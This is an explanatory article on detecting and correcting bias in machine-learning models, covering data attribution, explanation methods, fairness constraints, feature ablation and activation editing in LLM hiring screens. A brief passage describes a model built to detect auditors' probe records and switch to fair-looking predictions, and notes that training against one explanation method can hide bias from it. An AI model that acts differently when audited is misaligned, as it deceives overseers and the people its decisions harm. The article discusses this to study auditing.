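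To limit the search, Gopher starts with patterns that have one condition and drops any that cover too few records, usually less than 5%. It then combines the others, keeping a combination only if it has more responsibility than either of its parts. On a dataset of 1,000 bank customers, it considered 13,625 patterns with up to four conditions in 17.5 seconds.

### What Gopher found

Pradhan and colleagues tried Gopher on three public datasets, then retrained the models to check how much bias each deletion really removed. These are the results for the top pattern in each:

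| Dataset | Model | Share of data deleted | Reduction in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Logistic regression | 5.0% | 55.2% |
| American incomes | Neural network | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| New York stop, question and frisk | Logistic regression | 16.9% | 25.6% |

In the German data, where the bias favoured older people, the top pattern was women aged 45 or over. In the income data, one of Gopher's patterns was married men who worked for the federal government for less than 40 hours a week. This points to a real fault in the dataset, which gives household income for married people and contains more married men than married women, so married men appear to earn more than they do. An engineer who knew this could look for individual incomes instead of deleting anyone's records. Earlier studies had reported the fault, though, so the test shows that Gopher can rediscover a known problem, which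 is easier than finding a new one.

Gopher was weakest on the neural network, where its second-order formula greatly underestimated the effect of deleting a group. This weakness matters because many current systems are neural networks far larger than the one tested, which had a single layer of ten nodes. A simpler method, a decision tree fitted to the influence of individual records, did slightly better than Gopher on the police data. The tree's best pattern removed 27% of the bias by deleting 13.2% of the records. Gopher also doesn't directly measure how a deletion affects accuracy. It favours small groups because deleting them should reduce accuracy less.

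Gopher can also suggest changing records instead of deleting them. For the older women in the German data, its suggested change was to record them as men under 45, which would reduce the bias by 42%. This helps diagnose the bias because it shows which features matter, but using it as a repair would mean inventing customers.

Explanation methods show more promise for finding harmful records that look normal. Pradhan and colleagues planted malicious records designed to make a model less fair, and a standard outlier detector found none of them. When they grouped similar records and ranked the groups by estimated influence, the top two groups contained almost 70% of the planted records.

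### Three questions about hate speech

It is easier to find one convincing example of a biased explanation than to show that explanations identify bias reliably. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied models that classify online comments as toxic or harmless. They tested whether explanations can be used to identify biased predictions, pick the fairest of several models, and help reduce bias during training.

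The researchers kept comments from two collections that mentioned a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish), leaving out slurs. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for the task, and gave written instructions to three newer ones with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They also tried versions of these models with standard remedies for bias, such as balancing the training data. They applied 16 variants of explanation methods, including a form of SHAP but not LIME.

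Their main measure of bias was "individual unfairness", the change in a prediction when someone swaps the group that a comment mentions. Suppose a model is 70% sure that a comment about Muslims is toxic. If the figure would be 55% for Christians and 61% for Jews, the individual unfairness is

|70 − (55 + 61)/2| = 12 points.

They also measured differences between groups in accuracy, in false positives (harmless comments classified as toxic) and in false negatives (toxic comments the model missed). From each explanation they took the score of the word that named the group. If several words named it, they used the score furthest from zero.

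**Can explanations identify biased predictions?** Wang and colleagues answer yes, for the better methods. They calculated the correlation between the score of the group word and individual unfairness. For race, in the larger collection of comments, some of the results were:

| Explanation method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (hide the word and see how much the prediction changes) | 0.66 | 0.26 |
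| Attention (how much weight the model's attention mechanism gives the word) | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient (how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the word's internal representation) | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP (a way of estimating SHAP scores) | 0.21 | 0.02 |

These versions of occlusion and gradient ignore whether the word pushed the prediction up or down. The form of SHAP tested in the paper did badly, which should worry anyone who uses it by default. A correlation of 0.32 is rather low for a method the paper calls effective, but the method can still help decide which predictions to read first. When Qwen3-4B's predictions about race were split into halves by gradient score, the average unfairness was 5.02 points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half.

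This test is partly circular. Occlusion removes the group word, and individual unfairness is measured by replacing it, so the two should be related. An engineer who can swap the words can also measure the unfairness without an explanation. Explanations would be more useful when nobody has a full list of words to swap. Wang and colleagues imitated that situation by looking only at the scores of a few pronouns, while still measuring unfairness with 222 words for each gender, and the results hardly changed.

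Asking a language model whether an answer was biased worked less well. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its 4,000 predictions, and those were less unfair on average than the rest. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better but still much worse than the gradient method. Neither was among the strongest models even in 2025, so this is weak evidence about how well current models can detect bias.

In a small study, six people looked at explanations for 48 correct predictions and rated how biased each prediction seemed. When the explanations came from occlusion, the ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the measured unfairness. The correlation was only 0.12 for the explanations they found easiest to interpret, so an explanation that is easy to interpret doesn't necessarily help people find bias.

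Wang and colleagues found that explanations could not reliably pick the fairest model. They used explanations to rank the ordinary and corrected versions of each model by how much each version relied on group words in a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, then checked the ranking against individual unfairness on separate test comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as simply measuring unfairness on the validation set, which ranked all versions of the newer models correctly. Neither approach predicted the differences in accuracy or error rates between groups better than chance.

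They suspect that remedies for bias also change how the explanation scores behave, so that a score of 0.2 in one model doesn't mean the same as 0.2 in another. The hiring company would have the same problem if it chose between two models by comparing their SHAP scores for sex, so it should compare the models' decisions instead.

**Can explanations reduce bias during training?** Often they can. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on group words:

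total loss = error on the task + α × reliance on group words.

A larger α makes the model ignore those words more. They chose α to balance accuracy and fairness on validation data, whereas an earlier study with less encouraging results had looked only at accuracy. The penalty usually reduced the difference in false negatives by a lot and lowered accuracy only slightly, but it didn't improve every measure. With one explanation method, the difference in false negatives between comments about Black and white people fell from 8.9 points to 2.1, but the difference in accuracy rose from 1.6 points to 3.3.

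Combining the penalty with training data in which the group words had been swapped brought individual unfairness close to zero, which shows that the model's output barely depended on those words. The model could still be biased in other ways. Earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite found that hate-speech detectors were biased against African American English, and a comment in that dialect may not contain any group words.

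Training a model to have low scores for group words could also hide the bias from anyone who checks it with the same method. This happened with attention, which became much worse at identifying biased predictions after training penalised attention to group words. Occlusion and most of the gradient methods that ignore direction still worked. Engineers who train with one explanation method should therefore check the result with another.

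### Do fairer models have better explanations?

An earlier study, *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, seems to contradict some of this. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) found that fairness and explainability vary independently. They trained models to recognise five medical occupations from short biographies, and to predict which human right a country had violated from the facts of a court case. They used five methods meant to make models fairer, and three that make a model choose a few words or paragraphs and base its prediction only on those. They measured how much performance differed between groups, how faithful the explanations were, and how well those explanations matched passages that people or, for the court cases, software had chosen as evidence.

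Improving the match with human choices did not reliably improve fairness, or the reverse. In the court cases, one explanation method raised the match with the chosen passages from 48.8% to 57.1%, but the performance gap between Eastern European countries and the rest grew from 0.2 points to 0.6. For the biographies, the most successful fairness method cut the gap between men and women from 2.0 points to 1.0, but the match with human choices fell from 52.0% to 49.4%. Many of these changes are small, and the study covers only two English datasets, so calling the two properties "independent" may be too strong, but it seems safe to say that neither guarantees the other.

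The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Brandl and colleagues compared whole models, a task at which explanations also failed in Wang and colleagues' hate-speech study. Brandl and colleagues asked whether explanations were good in general, while Wang and colleagues looked only at the words that named a group. The hate-speech study also found that the more faithful methods were not consistently better at detecting bias.

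Explanations exposed an extreme bias in the 2023 study. For one experiment, the researchers kept only female nurses and psychologists and only male surgeons, dentists and physicians in the training data. The ordinary model then failed to identify any male nurses in the test data. Its explanations gave high scores to words such as "she" and "Mrs" for female nurses, while "he" counted against male nurses.

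### When explanations mislead

Many explanation methods fit a simple model that imitates the real one, and the imitation may be less accurate for some groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured this with four explanation methods and two kinds of model, on data about incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity, the agreement between the imitation and the real model, differed by up to 7% between groups and was up to 21% lower than average for disadvantaged groups. Some researchers treat such gaps as a form of bias in themselves. The gaps also make explanations less useful for finding bias.

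Balagopalan and colleagues prove a simple relation between the two models. Let e be the imitation's output minus the real model's. Then

gap in the imitation − gap in the real model = average e for men − average e for women.

Suppose the real hiring model accepts 50% of men and 25% of women, and the imitation accepts 50% of men and 35% of women. Someone who looked only at the imitation would see a gap of 15 percentage points instead of 25. If the imitation wrongly accepted as many women as it wrongly rejected, the gap would be right, but the explanations for those women would still be wrong. Giving more weight to the groups that the imitation matched poorly reduced the differences in fidelity between groups in some cases, but didn't eliminate them.

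Someone can also design a model to deceive an auditor. Popoola and Sheppard describe a 2020 demonstration by Slack and colleagues, in which a discriminatory model looked fair when tested with SHAP and LIME because it switched to harmless predictions whenever it detected the artificial records these methods use. A hiring model might, for example, classify a record of a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience as artificial.

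The survey extends this to every method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs. It argues that an unfair model could behave like a fair one on every record the auditor tries, so passing the audit does not prove fairness. The survey is inconsistent about the earlier research behind this claim, describing a paper by Anders and colleagues as an impossibility proof in one place and as a set of specific attacks in another. The argument also depends on the auditor's test records differing from real ones. This is a concern for an outside auditor who can reach the model only through a web form. The company's own engineers have the model and its training data, and they are more likely to mislead themselves by accident, for instance by deleting sex from the data and then reporting that it had no effect.

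### From dependence to unfairness

Even a perfectly faithful explanation shows only what a model depends on, not whether that dependence is unfair, and removing the dependence doesn't always help. Brandl and colleagues replaced names, titles and gendered pronouns in the biographies with neutral ones. The accuracy of recovering a person's gender from the model's internal representation fell from 93% to 65%, but the difference in performance between men and women grew from 2.0 points to 4.2.

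Sex can also get a high score in a fair model. Hardt and colleagues' method openly uses sex to set separate cut-offs, so that qualified men and women have the same chance. An attribution method applied to the final decisions would give sex a high score, perhaps higher than in the original, unfair model.

Popoola and Sheppard propose that people who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. This standard can detect unfairness that counting decisions misses. In their example, a lender approves two similar applicants from different groups, but its model penalises one of them more heavily for debt.

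To apply the standard, however, someone has to decide which respects are relevant. For the hiring model that uses only career breaks, the result depends on whether a break is relevant to the job. If it is, the company should compare women with breaks to men with breaks. The model passes because both groups get identical scores and, with the version of SHAP that ignores correlations, identical explanations. If a break is irrelevant, the company should compare women and men with the same qualifications. The model then fails because more of the women lose 24 points for a break. SHAP can't show whether a break is relevant, but evidence about how well people work after one would help.

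None of these methods reliably reveals that a model is predicting the wrong thing. In the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, race would have had no attribution score, because it was not an input. Searching for the records behind a difference in accuracy would also have turned up little, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients.

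## Correcting a model when the data cannot be fixed

The hiring company's engineers may know exactly how their model disadvantages women and still have no better records to train it on. They can try to correct the model itself, either by adding constraints during training or by editing the trained model. Either way, they have to add something the records lack, such as an assumption about how the recruiters went wrong or a judgement about what is relevant to the job.

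### A fairness constraint that improves accuracy

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate when the data are wrong, even though it rules out some of the models that fit those data best. The proof assumes that the best possible rule accepts the same share of both groups and has the same error rate in both, with its errors spread evenly. It also assumes that bias affects only the disadvantaged group's records, by randomly removing some people who deserve a favourable label or giving them an unfavourable one, whatever their other features.

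A simplified version of the hiring company fits these assumptions. Half the men and half the women have a strong file. Of the applicants with strong files, 80% could do the job, and of those with weak files, 20% could. The recruiters judged every man correctly but rejected half of the able women at random:

| | Applicants | Able | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, strong file | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Men, weak file | 300 | 60 | 60 |
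| Women, strong file | 200 | 160 | 80 |
| Women, weak file | 200 | 40 | 20 |

An ordinary model accepts applicants whose chance of being labelled "hired" is above 50%. That chance is 80% for men with strong files but 40% for women with strong files, so the model rejects every woman.

Now suppose the engineers require an equal opportunity gap of zero on these records, which means accepting the same share of hired men and hired women. Accepting everyone with a strong file satisfies this, because it accepts 240 of the 300 hired men and 80 of the 100 hired women, or 80% of each. The possible models compare like this:

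| Model accepts | Errors according to the records | Errors according to true ability |
|---|---|---|
| Only men with strong files | 220 | 320 |
| Everyone with a strong file | 260 | 200 |
| Nobody | 400 | 500 |

The first model makes the fewest errors on the records, but it violates the constraint. Of the models that satisfy the constraint, the second makes the fewest errors on the records, and it is also the best on the true labels.

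If the labels are too unreliable, the constraint can backfire, because rejecting everybody also treats hired men and hired women alike. For mislabelling, Blum and Stangl show that the method works if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

Here r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η is the error rate of the best rule, and ν is the share of deserving people in that group who get the wrong label. For the company, this is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.28, so the method works. If the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, it works for any ν below 1.

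Similar corrections are less robust. Equalised odds is stricter because it also requires the model to accept the same share of people with unfavourable labels in each group. On the company's records, the right model accepts 40% of the rejected women and only 20% of the rejected men, because many of those women were in fact able. Equalised odds would rule that model out. Reweighting can recover the right model from either missing examples or wrong labels, but it can fail when both occur, because the two distortions may cancel out in the overall hiring rate and leave no difference to correct. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the positive result to other constraints and kinds of bias, but only when the true data meet certain conditions.

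### Why engineers can't check the assumptions

As before, the same records could come from a company whose recruiters made no mistakes and where only 100 women could do the job, 80 with strong files and 20 with weak ones. The model trained with the constraint would still accept 200 women, of whom 120 could not do the job. The constraint adds 40 errors in this case, whereas it prevented 120 in the first.

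Blum and Stangl note that engineers can infer ν by comparing the groups. Women's hiring rate is half of men's, so if equal shares of men and women are able, the recruiters missed half of the able women. But whether the shares are equal is what is in dispute, and Blum and Stangl acknowledge that the assumption is not realistic everywhere. It has some support in policing, where groups can have very different arrest rates for crimes they commit about equally often. The company would need similar evidence from outside its records, such as the trial hires described earlier.

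The assumption that mislabelling is random seems even less safe. Suppose the recruiters had hired 100 of the able women, all with strong files. The right model would then accept every hired woman but only 80% of hired men. It would appear to favour women, so it would violate the constraint. Kallus and Zhou worried about this pattern, in which women had to be better than men to get into the records.

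The causes of bias are also hard to tell apart. A model may penalise women because the labels reflect prejudice, or because the data omit something relevant to the job that is more common among women. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) notes that these two causes often look the same in practice.

### Switching off features

Engineers often know things about a job that aren't in the records, for example that it makes no difference whether an applicant is "Mr" or "Ms". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SHIFT for using such knowledge and tests it on short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could do equally well by learning either profession or gender. Reweighting can't help here, because there are no female professors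 or male nurses to give more weight to.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The individual units of such a model usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break down the model's internal numbers x into a few active features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

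Each v is the direction that represents a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep those with large effects. In this experiment there were 67.
2. Read texts that activate each feature, look at the words it makes more or less likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
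3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
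| After further training as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In the gender column, a prediction of "nurse" counts as a guess that the person is a woman, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. The original classifier had mostly learned gender. Switching off the features closed 86% of the gap between it and the classifier trained on balanced data. Further training closed the rest, even though it used only male professors and female nurses.

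Marks and colleagues also used the balanced data to choose which 55 features to switch off. This gave the same overall accuracy as the researchers' own choices, 88.5%, so their judgement was a good substitute for balanced data, which the experiment assumed was unavailable. SHIFT does not require a list of suspicious words in advance, unlike the penalty on group words that Wang and colleagues used for hate speech.

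### Was the test too easy?

The main objection is that SHIFT was unnecessary for this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that a new classifier trained on the biased biographies after deleting pronouns and gendered titles reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with further training. That result came from an early layer of the language model. At the layer Marks and colleagues had used, the figure was 86.5%.

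The post also shows that much of SHIFT's success came from features close to individual words. Switching off only the 10 features at the model's input gave 85.6% accuracy. So these data could be cleaned, and the experiment doesn't show that SHIFT works where cleaning fails. The post's criticism is only that the test was too simple. Deleting words isn't always enough, though, as Brandl and colleagues found with medical biographies.

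SHIFT has also worked outside the original experiment. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model and repeated the procedure on Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, using product reviews as well as biographies. Switching off features again made biased classifiers more accurate. The automated judge agreed only moderately with people about which features concerned gender (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Shan and Mueller (2025) found that switching off selected features in Gemma-2-9B reduced stereotypes linking race and gender to professions without making the model worse at recognising names.

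The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reran SHIFT on the same kind of biographies and matched its accuracy with a faster method that needs fewer features. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports that blocking features linked to artefacts in medical notes improved predictions, while blocking the same number of features linked to mortality made them worse. This supports the general idea that blocking selected features can correct a model, but the study did not test fairness between groups.

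In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) advises against using a benchmark that grew out of SHIFT, because in some tests autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained. This counts against the benchmark more than against the original SHIFT experiment, which measured the classifier's accuracy directly.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. Autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values did nearly as well on standard tests as properly trained ones. On a measure of how interpretable their features were, for instance, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the properly trained ones. A feature can therefore look meaningful to a person without being a concept the model uses. The paper didn't test SHIFT, but an engineer who has only biased data can't run the balanced test that reassured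 Marks and colleagues, and has to rely on how the features look.

### Bias that comes back in realistic job applications

Many employers now screen applicants with large language models that somebody else trained. The employers' engineers can't clean the training data, so the obvious correction is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models pairs of applications that differed only in signs of race or gender, mainly names, and asked whether to interview the candidate. When the prompts were simple and included a warning against bias, the models recommended interviews at almost the same rate across groups.

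They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Although the warnings were still there, the gaps returned and reached 12 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, for example, rose from 2 points to 11. Any bias favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

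Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When the prompt described Meta and allowed only a "yes" or "no" answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason first removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an employer who read it would have seen no sign of bias.

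Hiding names wouldn't have been enough. The models also favoured otherwise anonymous applicants who belonged to an alumni group of a historically Black college.

### Editing the model's internal directions

Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing the model's internal numbers. They ran artificial texts about different groups through each model and averaged its internal activations for each group. The difference between two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that separates, say, men from women. The edit moves every new activation v to the midpoint b along that direction:

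v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

If men average 6 along the direction and women average 2, the midpoint is 4. The edit sets every applicant's value to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender, in every layer and at every word or part of a word.

The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always fell below 2.5, even in the realistic settings. The edit also reduced the bias from college affiliations, although the researchers had found the directions using different, artificial texts. In settings without bias, the share of applicants each model accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

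To measure side effects, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

Three of these losses are small, but a loss of 3.7 points is harder to ignore. The details of the edit also matter, since simply setting the directions to zero badly damaged the Gemma-3 models. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model picks good applicants, so the effect on hiring quality remains unclear. The edits covered only Black and white candidates and men and women, and most prompts had no detailed job description. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

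### What later audits found

Studies from 2026 mostly retest the bias rather than the edit, and they all find that instructions are a weak remedy. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), asking two models to ignore race and gender only partly reduced their biases, and one model's bias towards women grew slightly.

The direction of the bias is less settled. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or white people. GPT-3.5, the one model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. The models from 2024 to April 2026 either had no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Most newer models also favoured women, though GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap for either race or gender. These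 results fit Karvonen and Marks's findings, but the gaps are smaller.

The result can be the opposite for other attributes or decisions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that 29 models favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled candidates. An edit for race and gender would not be designed to correct that penalty. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advert could put non-white candidates ahead, while language about cultural fit could put them behind.

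A model's bias on pay can also differ from its bias on hiring. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions, whether it acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Part of this gap came from adjectives such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which the researchers had added to match gender stereotypes. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most models rated women as more hirable than men but recommended paying them less.

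An engineer who corrected for a supposed bias against women by adding a few points to their scores could therefore increase an existing bias in their favor. Moving everyone to a midpoint doesn't require the engineer to know which way the bias runs.

### Simpler corrections

The hiring company might not need to retrain its model. In the example with strong and weak files, the ordinary model gives women a score of 40% if their files are strong and 10% if they are weak. For men, the scores are 80% and 20%. If the engineers set a cut-off of 50% for men and 30% for women, they get exactly the model that the fairness constraint produced.

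Hardt and colleagues show that separate cut-offs are enough for equal opportunity, while equalised odds may also require making some decisions partly at random. Cut-offs take little work, but engineers who choose them from the old hiring labels make the same assumptions as Blum and Stangl. They also have to know the sex of every new applicant. If a language model's bias varies with the job advert, a cut-off that works for one vacancy may be wrong for the next.

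Another option is to retrain only the last layer of a neural network, which combines its internal features into an answer. The best-known version needs only a small sample with equal numbers from each group. It is meant to work because the network has already learned useful features but relies too much on the wrong ones. The hiring company could draw this sample from the 200 old applications that new assessors had judged. A balanced sample of the old decisions would make the groups equal in size, but the labels would still come from the recruiters.

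*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) makes an optimistic claim for this method in its title. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy for the worst-served groups, but that the retrained models could still rely on misleading patterns.

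The SHIFT experiment roughly compares correcting a model with balancing its training data. A classifier trained on balanced data, as a new final step on top of an unchanged language model, did about as well as SHIFT with further training. Engineers who can find enough examples of male nurses and female professors may therefore have no reason to inspect 67 features by hand.

### What each correction needs

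The corrections need different things, and some of these may be unavailable:

| Correction | Group labels | Clean sample | Access to the model | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness constraint in training | For the training records | Not if the assumptions hold | Ability to retrain it | How the labels went wrong |
| Separate cut-offs | For past and new applicants | Reliable outcomes for choosing the cut-offs | Scores only | Which fairness gap to close |
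| Retraining the last layer | For the balanced sample | Yes, but a small one | Internal features and the last layer | Whether the new labels are reliable |
| SHIFT | None | Only to check the result | All relevant internals, plus autoencoders | Which features are legitimate |
| Editing directions | For artificial example texts | Only to check the result | Internals of every layer | Which attributes to neutralise |

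An employer that uses a commercial model through a website cannot use the last three methods, because it lacks the necessary access to the model. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but they could edit only models whose weights anyone can download.

Even with full access, it can be hard to judge which features are legitimate. Most people would switch off a feature that responds to "she", but whether to switch off one that responds to career breaks again depends on whether a break is relevant to the job.

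The company's own model is so simple that applying SHIFT to it would mean deleting columns. The engineers could choose separate cut-offs in an afternoon, but without the trial hires they could only guess how many able women those cut-offs would help.

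## Testing for bias that remains after mitigation

Suppose the hiring company's engineers choose separate cut-offs for men and women, and the statistical parity gap falls to zero. There may still be other unfairness that this measure can't detect. Residual bias is bias that engineers can still measure after mitigation, so how much they find depends on what they test.

The citation "Zhao et al. (2022)" could refer to either of two papers on bias that remains after mitigation. *Men Also Do Laundry* by Dora Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023) is about bias in combinations of features, and *Fairness and Explainability* by Yuying Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023) is about differences in the quality of explanations.

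### Balanced separately, unbalanced together

Dora Zhao and colleagues studied programs that label the objects or actions in a photograph and guess whether the person is a woman or a man. Earlier researchers had measured bias amplification one attribute at a time, for example by checking whether a program linked laptops with men more strongly than its training pictures did. But 78.8% of the pictures in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, contain more than one labelled object.

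A combination of features can skew toward a different gender than each feature does on its own. In imSitu, a collection of pictures of people doing things, most pictures of unloading show men, and so do most pictures taken indoors. But most pictures of people unloading indoors show women, often with laundry or dishes.

Here is an invented collection of 400 office photographs with the same problem:

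| Objects in the picture | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop and headset | 80 | 20 |
| Laptop only | 20 | 80 |
| Headset only | 20 | 80 |
| Neither | 80 | 20 |

Of the 200 pictures with a laptop, 100 show women, and so do 100 of the 200 pictures with a headset. An engineer who checked each object separately would find balance, but 80% of the pictures with both objects show women.

Suppose a program can't make out the people clearly and has to guess from the objects. It does best by answering "woman" when it sees both objects or neither, and "man" when it sees only one. On 400 new pictures with the same mix, it gets 80% right. But it labels all 100 people with both objects as women, so the women's share of that group rises from 80% to 100%. Their share of everyone with a laptop stays at 50%, because the program also labels everyone with only a laptop as a man.

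To measure this, Dora Zhao and colleagues give each combination m and group g a bias score:

b(m, g) = pictures with m and g / all pictures with m.

They calculate the score once from the training labels and once from the program's predictions on test pictures. The difference is Δ. With two groups, they count Δ only where the training score is above one half, meaning that the combination already leaned towards that group. Multi-attribute bias amplification is then

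100 × (sum of |Δ|) / (number of combinations).

Single objects count as combinations too, so the office example has three: laptops, headsets, and the pair. Their changes are 0, 0 and 20 points, which average 6.7. The older measure covers only laptops and headsets individually, so it gives zero.

A test on handwritten digits confirmed that real programs can behave like this. The researchers turned corner pixels white so that no single corner was related to the digit's group, but some pairs of corners were closely related to it. For one pair, the share of images in one group rose from 80% in the training data to 99% in the predictions. The existing measures gave a score of 0.0, and the new measure gave 9.2.

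The digits also show why the new measure ignores plus and minus signs. In another version of the test, one attribute's score rose by 61 points and another's fell by 60, so the old measure averaged them to about zero.

### What the balanced COCO test found

In the COCO test, the researchers repeated pictures until each of 52 objects appeared about equally often with women and men. They then trained five networks on this balanced collection. The average result was −1.9 on the single-attribute measure and 21.9 on the new one.

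This comparison exaggerates the difference, because −1.9 is an average of positive and negative changes and 21.9 an average of absolute ones. The full results are:

| | Single objects | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, with signs | −1.9 | −16.3 |
| Average absolute change | 5.5 | 21.9 |

When only absolute changes are compared, the change is still four times as large when the measure includes combinations. But the average signed change for combinations is −16.3, which means that the networks mostly weakened the links in their training data. The average absolute change is 21.9, of which 2.8 came from strengthening links and 19.1 from weakening them, so only about an eighth of the "amplification" was amplification in the ordinary sense.

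Dora Zhao and colleagues count changes in both directions because either can do harm. A program that strengthened the link between women and baking would reinforce a stereotype. In imSitu, 52% of the pictures of typing show women, and a program that recognised fewer of them would weaken the link between women and typing, which could make working women less visible. Zhao and colleagues recommend publishing the signed and absolute figures together, which seems wise, since 21.9 alone is misleading.

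### How much of the change is noise?

The measure gives every combination equal weight, including those that appear in a single picture. Suppose the training data contain one picture of a bus and a banana, which also shows a woman, and the test data contain two such pictures, one with a woman and one with a man. Even if a program labels both test pictures correctly, the women's share falls from 100% to 50%, so the measured change is 50 points.

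In the balanced COCO test, the combination of a bus and a banana was the largest contributor, with a change of 100 points. A change that large is possible only if the combination appeared with just one gender in training and the program predicted it only with the other. The result is probably based on very few photographs.

Noise of this kind would explain why the changes were mostly negative, because a combination with only one or two training pictures often starts at 100% and can't go higher. The noise could also help explain why the measured amplification grew with the number of objects in a combination, since larger combinations are rarer. The published margin of error for the 21.9 is only 0.2, but it describes the variation between five training runs on the same pictures and doesn't cover chance differences in which pictures were collected.

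The digit experiment suggests that the effect is real, but its size is uncertain. Engineers could calculate what a perfect program would score on the same test pictures and compare their own program's score with that. They could also ignore combinations with fewer than, say, 30 different pictures. Repeated pictures shouldn't count, because balancing a collection by repetition makes rare combinations look more common than they are.

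### Five remedies compared

The researchers then returned to the unbalanced COCO data, in which 30.9% of the pictures show women, and tried five existing remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Single objects (signed) | All combinations (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.6 | 14.5 |
| Oversampling | Repeats pictures to balance each object | 1.1 | 14.0 |
| Corpus constraints | Adjusts predictions to match rates in the training data | 3.8 | 14.9 |
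| Adversarial training | Discourages internal features from which a second network can guess gender | −0.7 | 17.1 |
| Domain-independent training | Learns "woman with laptop" and "man with laptop" separately | 0.4 | 12.6 |
| Data repair | Keeps a subset of pictures in which combinations are better represented | 0.3 | 17.2 |

Data repair came closest to zero on the old measure, but increased multi-attribute amplification from 14.5 to 17.2. It also kept only 6,000 of the 18,177 training pictures, so the smaller dataset may explain some of the increase. On imSitu, data repair reduced multi-attribute amplification from 37.5 to 16.2, far more than any other method. But a related measure of how much attributes influence the program's guesses about gender rose from 20.6 to 24.2.

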